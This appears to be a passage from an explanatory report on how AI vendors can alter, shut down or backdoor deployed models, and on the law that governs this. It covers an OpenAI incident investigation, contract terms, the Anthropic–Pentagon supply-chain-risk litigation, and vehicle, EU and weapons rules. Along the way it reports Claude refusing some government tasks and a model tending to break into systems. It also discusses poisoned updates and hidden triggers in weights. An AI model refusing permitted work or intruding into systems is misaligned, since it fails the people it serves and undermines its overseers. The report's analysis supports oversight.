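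OpenAI's report also contains reassuring claims, including one quoted by CyberScoop that the tendency to break into systems can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. METR didn't check this claim. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged advisers to validate its key findings, including CrowdStrike, the security firm that released the failed update of 2024. That is better than no check, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, and METR at least published its own report.

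### Audits by promise and by law

OpenAI didn't have to give METR access. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told the newspaper that companies still decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and he wants Congress to require reporting. European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work, The Next Web notes. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reports. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents, which METR could only request.

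Most of the new audit schemes still rely on the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and it sets no legal penalty for a company that fails its audit. An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. An auditor could confirm that xAI requires two people to approve a new prompt and still miss an occasion when somebody bypassed them.

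Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would be much better placed than METR was to notice warning signs like those of May and June as they appeared. Their main weakness is that they would work at the vendor, so they would probably never know if the warehouse further trained its robot's model or removed a safeguard. The arrangement also depends on the company continuing to want it. METR says it considered, while drafting and editing its report, whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

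A law can take that choice away from the company, as Illinois's SB 315 does. But a compulsory audit isn't necessarily independent. Enron had to publish audited accounts, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from the company when it collapsed in 2001. Congress then set up a public board to inspect auditors. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, took a similar but milder approach. AI auditors would register with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. Such a register makes it easier to expose a bad auditor, but it doesn't require anyone to examine a particular robot or agent in use.

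### How transport investigators work

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, has powers that no AI auditor in these schemes can count on. Taxpayers fund it, and it decides which questions to ask. It can subpoena evidence and take an aircraft's recorders to its own laboratory. Manufacturers take part in its investigations because they understand their machines best, but the NTSB writes the report and publishes much of the evidence behind it.

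The NTSB was in charge of the investigation into a fatal 2018 Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California. When Tesla published details of the crash while the NTSB was still investigating, the NTSB removed it from the investigation, although Tesla says it withdrew. In the OpenAI investigation, by contrast, the company decided what the investigators could publish.

AI companies have a reason to want limits, since the transcripts might reveal how they train their models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doesn't think this justifies special treatment. She told the newspaper that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Similar access seems right for serious accidents, as long as investigators can keep real trade secrets out of the published version. The company shouldn't be the only one to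 decide what counts as a secret.

The NTSB has limits too. It can recommend changes but can't order them, and it normally starts work only after an accident. It is also slow. Its final report on the Uber crash took 20 months, while METR published six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A vendor might replace a model several times in 20 months. The NTSB partly solves this problem by releasing preliminary findings, as it did about two months after the Uber crash. An investigator of AI incidents could do the same if the law required the company to preserve the model and its logs in the meantime.

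## Can a contract limit what a vendor does to its model?

The law may not require a vendor to preserve an old model after an accident, but an owner can ask for this in the contract. The contract can also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, or forbid some changes. If the vendor breaks a promise, the owner has to notice the breach, prove it and persuade a court to grant a remedy, and by then the robot may have been behaving differently for months.

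### Terms worth asking for

Suppose the warehouse is negotiating with the vendor of the model behind its robot and mail agent. The most useful term is probably a *fixed version*, a promise to use the same weights until an agreed date. The warehouse could then run its safety tests once and rely on the results until then.

A promise about weights alone isn't enough, because a model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same. This happened in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's servers spoiled some of Claude's answers. The contract should therefore also cover the vendor's system prompt, its safety filters and the settings that control how the model picks words. It would be better still for the vendor to promise results. For example, it could agree that the mail agent will refuse no more than 2% of an agreed test set of valid invoices, and that the warehouse may repeat the test whenever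 it likes.

Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the warehouse also needs enough notice to test the replacement and fix whatever breaks. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because a dangerous hole shouldn't stay open for 60 days. But a vendor could call almost any change a security fix, so the contract could require it to explain each urgent change within a few days and keep the old version available unless that version is dangerous.

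A *suspension right* lets the vendor cut off a customer before any court has reviewed the dispute. Vendors need this power to deal with fraud. But suddenly cutting off a robot could cause an accident, so the contract should require time for a safe stop, a stated reason and someone the customer can appeal to.

An *audit right* lets the customer or an outside expert inspect the vendor's records of releases and approvals. METR's experience at OpenAI shows how much an audit depends on details such as who chooses the material and who can cut the published report. A single warehouse is unlikely to get this right, but a group of customers might be able to pay for an auditor together.

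Under an *escrow* agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of its product with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. Software buyers have used escrow for source code for decades. Escrow is harder for a large AI model because the customer would also need expensive hardware and the software that runs the model. The vendor would also worry that somebody could steal the deposited copy of its most valuable asset. The third party should check that the copy runs, or the customer may discover too late that a file is missing.

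Finally, an *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually from claims by outsiders, and a *liability cap* limits the total that one side can owe the other. Suppose the warehouse pays €2,000 a month and the cap equals twelve months' fees, or €24,000. If an unannounced change to the model stops work for three days at a cost of €30,000 a day, the warehouse loses €90,000 and can recover little more than a quarter of it. Vendors have a fair reason for caps, because one fault can hit thousands of customers on the same day. A higher cap for deliberate changes that the vendor didn't announce would be a sensible compromise, since the vendor can easily avoid making them. (People injured by a robot never signed the contract, so their claims raise different questions.)

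Most customers can't negotiate any of this and accept the vendor's standard terms. In the terms they published for business customers in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both capped their liability at roughly a year's fees and kept the right to suspend customers who broke the rules or endangered the service. Both promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, but neither promised to cover losses from a change in the model's behaviour.

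The two companies differed more in how they retired models. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a public model, while OpenAI announced shutdown dates on a public page, with notice that varied by model. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. That would help an investigator who needed to rerun an old model, but it doesn't give customers the right to keep using one.

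### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon couldn't get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, even though it has far more bargaining power than a warehouse operator. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example,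 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't account for how much surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do.

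The government wanted similar terms from all its AI vendors. On 9 January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for federal agencies, published for comment a draft clause that would require AI vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. Such a clause binds a vendor only once it is in the vendor's contract.

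Supporters of the Pentagon's position think elected governments should decide how to fight wars. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

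This objection would be very strong if Anthropic had added its two limits after the Pentagon came to depend on Claude, but they had been in the Pentagon's usage policy all along. The Pentagon was asking for a new right, which Anthropic was entitled to refuse. The Pentagon was free to buy from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

The Pentagon had a better complaint about one of Anthropic's proposals. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the two limits if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. If he described the offer correctly, it was a poor one, because officers in combat can't wait for a company's permission. Even this limit would have existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no means of blocking a use it hadn't approved.

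On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

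Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed time up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Formal letters dated 3 March then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the designations applied to all of the company's affiliates, products and services. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

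### From a remote shutdown to a poisoned update

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in four pages on 2 March. He feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company believed someone had crossed its limits. He also warned that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic fed it new data. The Pentagon, he said, would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

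Remote shutdown is reasonable to fear in general. Someone remotely locked John Deere harvesters after Russian troops took them to Chechnya, and a vendor that hosts its own model can replace it without asking anyone. But Anthropic didn't host Claude Gov, and its executives said under oath that the company had little access to it.

According to their declarations, Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down the model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor, and it couldn't see what anyone asked the model. One monitoring tool scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. The model was also static, so it couldn't drift. Anthropic couldn't patch it like ordinary software, so any change meant training a new model to replace it completely. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model on prompts that resembled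 real work, and the Pentagon decided when to put it into service.

The government offered no evidence against any of this, so Lin treated it as fact. No independent expert had inspected the systems for the court. But the Pentagon controlled those systems and had a strong incentive to disprove Anthropic's claims, so the lack of any rebuttal is strong evidence for them.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the final round of argument, the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The department now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new model it had secretly poisoned.

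The new argument was better than the old one, because neither isolation nor ordinary testing reliably protects a customer against a backdoor trained into the model before delivery. But the government presented no evidence of these weaknesses, and Lin noted that it had done nothing to show its own tests were inadequate. Her ruling was fair given the evidence before her, but it doesn't prove that other buyers' tests will find a backdoor.

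The new argument also applied to every other vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. It cited the company's statements in the press, refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive's remark questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic took no action over the military operation, and Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

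None of this suggests that Anthropic was preparing sabotage, and the government's conduct made its fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an e-mail about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use.

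The dates make the fear even less plausible for the model already in service. Deployed models were static, so a quarrel in February couldn't have affected a model Anthropic had delivered earlier. To take revenge, Anthropic would have had to persuade the Pentagon to install a new version, and the Pentagon could have kept the old one while it looked for another supplier.

### The ruling in California

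On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no notice of the government's reasons and no chance to answer them beforehand. A chance to answer would have mattered because the main fear in Michael's memo rested on a technical misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

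The designation in her court relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a statute that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from work on national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. Just Security calls it a tailored authority for overriding the usual contracting process to protect the most sensitive military systems. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it.

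Lin read these words as aimed at covert acts and hacks. A company that openly insists on a contract term isn't acting covertly, and asking awkward questions doesn't make it an adversary. The statute's origins support her reading. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress required. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he had considered. He asserted that none was available but did not say which he had considered. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic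 was easier to decide, because the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from another vendor. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded the powers of his office. She didn't decide whether the two limits were wise, or whether the government should insist on "all lawful uses" in future contracts.

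### The ruling in Washington

The Pentagon had made a second designation under another statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September 2026, that court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The outcome depended largely on differences in wording.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
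|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
| How the court read it | Covert, hostile acts | Any manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

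Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives throughout the definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority disagreed because "manipulate", which appears twice in the definition, doesn't always imply bad intent. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

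Anthropic trains Claude and, by its own account, builds in restrictions that stop the model from doing certain things. The majority held that this training counted as manipulating Claude's design and operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would do the same to functions the department considered necessary and believed its contract allowed. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them, but thought its intentions made no difference.

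According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. It also relied on Claude's past refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

At the hearing in May, Katsas had said the model might not work in ways the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In their ruling, they left it to Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology. They rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation and held that hearing from the company beforehand wouldn't have changed his decision.

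There are good reasons to ignore the vendor's motive. A soldier whose system refuses an order is in the same danger whether the vendor acted from malice or conscience. Motives are also hard to prove, and a government that had to wait for proof of sabotage might get it too late.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic cites her dissent and argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

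The wording gives some support to that narrower view. When a law lists sabotage and malicious acts and then adds "or otherwise manipulate", readers would normally expect "manipulate" to mean something similar. If it covers any arranging or controlling of a product, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" add almost nothing, because a saboteur also arranges or controls the product. But the same list includes "extract data" with no mention of motive, which supports the majority.

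A more practical problem with the broad reading is that almost any AI vendor could pose a supply-chain risk under the majority's definition. Every company that sells a language model trains it to refuse some requests, and every engineer who designs a product arranges how it works. The statute also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these requirements constrain him only to the extent that courts are willing to question his findings, and here the majority accepted them.

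A court could ignore the vendor's motive and ask whether the vendor changed the product secretly or without the customer's agreement. This narrower test would cover a poisoned update from a well-meaning company but not a restriction the customer knew about when it bought the product. It also fits the word "sabotage" better than a test that covers ordinary design work.

The two courts also describe Claude's restrictions differently. Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. The majority in Washington emphasised restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. Both descriptions can be true, because a vendor may train a model to refuse some things and rely on a contract to prohibit others. But evidence that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some things doesn't show that it would secretly train in the two limits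 it had openly put in a contract.

### Where the case stands

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had applied a different statute. In practice, the Pentagon needed only one win to keep excluding Claude. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported that Lin's injunction kept the ban lifted, but she had ruled only on the other designation and the two public orders. The Associated Press explains that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while the rest of the federal government remains free to use it.

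On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national-security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

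That argument is hard to accept, given how many companies train models to refuse things. But full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, so the September ruling may well stand unless the Supreme Court reviews it. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's separate appeal of an earlier order by Lin is on hold in California until the Washington case ends.

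### What contracts, isolation and trust can each do

The contract in this dispute restricted the customer. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. If it had learned of a breach, it could have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model, but it couldn't have stopped the model already in use.

A promise by Anthropic not to alter the model would have had a similar weakness. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". They were right that a vendor could do this. But as Lin pointed out, the argument undercut the Pentagon's case for the designation, because it meant that even signing the contract Hegseth demanded wouldn't have removed the supposed danger.

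Isolation worked much better against the danger that Michael first described. Anthropic couldn't have switched Claude off during an operation even if it had wanted to, which gave the Pentagon more assurance than any promise could have. But Anthropic also couldn't fix a fault quickly or notice if somebody was misusing the model. An army can reasonably accept those drawbacks for a system that people's lives depend on, but a warehouse with no engineers of its own might be safer with a vendor that can repair the model overnight.

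Even if a model is isolated, a customer currently has to trust the vendor about much of what happened during training. To rely less on trust, the customer could ask to have its own people examine the training data, search the weights for triggers, or use a second company's model to check important answers. It can also keep a version that has worked well for a year instead of installing each new one. These measures would protect the Pentagon against a disloyal employee at any vendor, whereas excluding Anthropic protects it against only one company, since the next vendor's model will be just as opaque.

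A contract can still help by requiring the vendor to list the kinds of task it has trained the model to refuse, promise that there are no others, and report any additions before delivery. The customer could then test the listed refusals and decide whether to accept them. With an honest vendor, this would prevent the sort of surprise that the health agency had with Claude. A vendor could still lie, but the list would make it much easier to prove that a hidden refusal was tampering and not just a disagreement over the terms.

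The contract should also cover the end of the relationship. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the move away from Claude and expected Anthropic to keep providing it in the meantime. It was odd to expect this of a company suspected of sabotage, but a transition period is a sensible way to change suppliers. A warehouse should secure the same arrangement before it signs, with the old version running unchanged until a replacement has passed its tests.

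## What do safety and security rules require?

A warehouse that can't negotiate good terms with its vendor may still benefit from safety and security rules that bind the vendor. These rules depend on the type of system, so a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, an office agent and an armed drone fall under different laws even if they all run the same model. Many of the rules don't apply yet.

| Rules | Who must comply | When they apply | Sanction |
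|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, as applied in the EU | Vehicle manufacturers | All new vehicles since July 2024 | Loss of the approval needed to sell the vehicle; EU fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Companies behind self-driving vehicles, and licensed operators | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Fines or loss of authorisation; prison for hiding safety information |
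| Connected-vehicle rule (US) | Carmakers and importers | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Fines of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the deal; prison for wilful breaches |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of connected products | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) | Manufacturers, and anyone who substantially modifies a machine | 20 January 2027 | Set by each country |
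| AI Act, rules on high-risk systems (EU) | Mainly providers, with some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons (US) | Pentagon officials and commanders | Current text since January 2023 | Refusal of approval; no fines |

### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling a vehicle. It covers both the vehicle and the manufacturer's "cyber security management system", meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025). According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

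An approval authority first examines the manufacturer's procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks and reduced them. The regulation's list of threats includes staff who misuse their access to the company's servers and outsiders who tamper with updates. After the sale, the manufacturer must watch for attacks, make sure investigators can analyse them, and report to the authority at least once a year.

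According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, but they must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers. A company that makes a flawed radio chip therefore has no obligations to the authority under Regulation 155, so the carmaker has to impose security requirements on it by contract.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, keep records of which software each vehicle type uses, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before releasing the update. Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell the driver what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version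 or enter a safe state. The regulation requires notice but not the owner's consent, so a manufacturer can comply while installing an update the owner would have refused.

Both regulations treat the manufacturer as the party that defends the vehicle, not as a possible threat. A bus could therefore comply with them even if its maker could stop it remotely, which was Ruter's worry about its Yutong bus.

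The United States deals with that worry by excluding certain suppliers. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans the import and sale of passenger cars containing Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for connecting the car to the outside world. A ban on communications hardware from those countries follows later. From model year 2027, carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission began refusing radio approval to most new foreign-made drone models.

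A country ban removes one kind of vendor that a hostile government could pressure, but it does not fix weak security at the remaining vendors. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek took over, for example, was an American brand with its own security flaw. The car rule also exempts most open-source software, one of the easier routes for a supply-chain attack. It covers only vehicles up to about 4.5 tonnes, which leaves out city buses. The department said it would deal with trucks and buses separately.

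Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and lawfully. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must then make sure the vehicle continues to meet that test. If an attack or a bad update made the vehicle unsafe, the company would have to fix it no matter who caused the problem, and the government could suspend the authorisation in the meantime.

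People who interfere with such a car fall mainly under older criminal law. In England and Wales, anyone who deliberately interferes with a vehicle when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person can go to prison for up to seven years. That clearly covers disabling the brakes, but it might not cover a protester who puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a taxi stopped in a quiet street.

A third UN regulation, No. 157, requires a recorder in cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. The recorder logs when the system starts, stops or prompts the driver to take over, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running at the time. It isn't required to log changes to software or settings, so it could help show that a car was running altered software, but not who altered it.

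Older vehicles are another gap, because cars stay on the road long after manufacturers stop making them. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to a UN working party about the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, including some in Regulation 155, and about which authority they concern. EU approval is also optional for vehicles built for the armed forces, the police or the fire service.

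### Robots and other connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network, including the warehouse robot and Yarbo's mowers. It excludes cars, certified aircraft and products made exclusively for defence or national security.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to report it to the national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out, a fuller notice within 72 hours of finding out, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets someone add malicious code to an update. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and these duties cover products it sold years ago.

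A manufacturer must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it. Makris's takeover of the Yarbo mowers was research, so on its own it probably wouldn't have triggered the reporting deadline. The limit avoids creating a list of every unfixed flaw, which attackers would be keen to steal. But it also means that owners may hear nothing about a dangerous flaw before someone malicious uses it.

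The main duties begin in December 2027 and address tampering more directly. Manufacturers will have to protect programs and settings against any "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". They will also have to record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data or functions, and supply security fixes for at least five years in most cases. Where automatic security updates make sense, they must be on by default, with an easy way to switch them off or postpone them. According to the Act, automatic updates may not suit industrial sites where they could interrupt work.

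Manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This rule helps in the case of the overnight patch that fixed a security flaw in the warehouse robot but also slowed it down. If the slower speed wasn't part of the fix, the vendor should have sent it as a separate update, and the warehouse could have accepted the fix and refused the slowdown. A vendor could reply that the robot had to slow down to be safe, and a regulator would need its own engineers to check that claim.

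From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also requires machines to log interventions in their safety software and any versions installed after the sale, and to keep each entry for five years. The log is meant to show the authorities that the machine complies with the law. The regulation doesn't entitle an injured worker to a copy, so the worker could face the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

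### AI systems

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and justice. The *provider*, usually the vendor, develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, usually the operator, uses it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned models and misleading inputs. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule against tampering, but it covers only tampering by unauthorised third parties. A vendor that changes its own system is not a third party, and on an ordinary reading the operator isn't one either. It is less clear whether an employee who exceeds their authority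 counts as one.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

Under Article 25, a deployer can become a system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and allowing some access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should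 adapt its system to a high-risk use. Most vendors will presumably add such a restriction, which would leave the new provider to meet the requirements without their help.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The rules will cover systems already on sale by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so some vendors may leave old designs unchanged.

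Cars, tractors, trains and aircraft are almost entirely outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the EU plans to add similar requirements to the safety laws that cover them. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army's armed drone is therefore outside both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and its protection depends on the government that buys it.

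### Weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to some less autonomous weapons. It is internal policy, so it binds manufacturers only through their contracts with the department.

Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that "unauthorized parties" could cause by interfering with the weapon. The directive's definition of failure includes enemy hacking, supply-chain infiltration, jamming and spoofing, so the department must test a weapon against opponents who are trying to make it fail, as well as against ordinary faults.

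Several requirements deal with loss of control. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request new instructions from an operator. Operators must have a clear display of the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions off. But the directive does not require a person to be able to stop every attack once it has begun. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander might exercise before launch. If an enemy jams the radio link, the limits on time and area may be the only remaining limits on the attack.

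Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A changed version needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that safety features work as before. The department must also show that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. This requirement is sensible, but quick reprogramming also makes the weapon a more useful target for anyone who gains control of the update channel.

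The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year includes a provision on such waivers. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks don't need the review. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed robot truck carrying ammunition would be exempt, although an enemy could do a lot of damage by taking it over.

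A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update this text within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. No new version appears to have come out since, so the 2023 text is probably still current.

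According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This addresses the fear behind the Anthropic dispute. It would give the government a clear claim against a vendor that openly switched off a system, but it wouldn't help anyone find a hidden change.

Since 8 September, the Pentagon has also had rules for software that its teams write with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-made change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. If a vendor later found a backdoor in one of its models, the Pentagon could use these records to trace the software written with that model.

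### Three interventions under these rules

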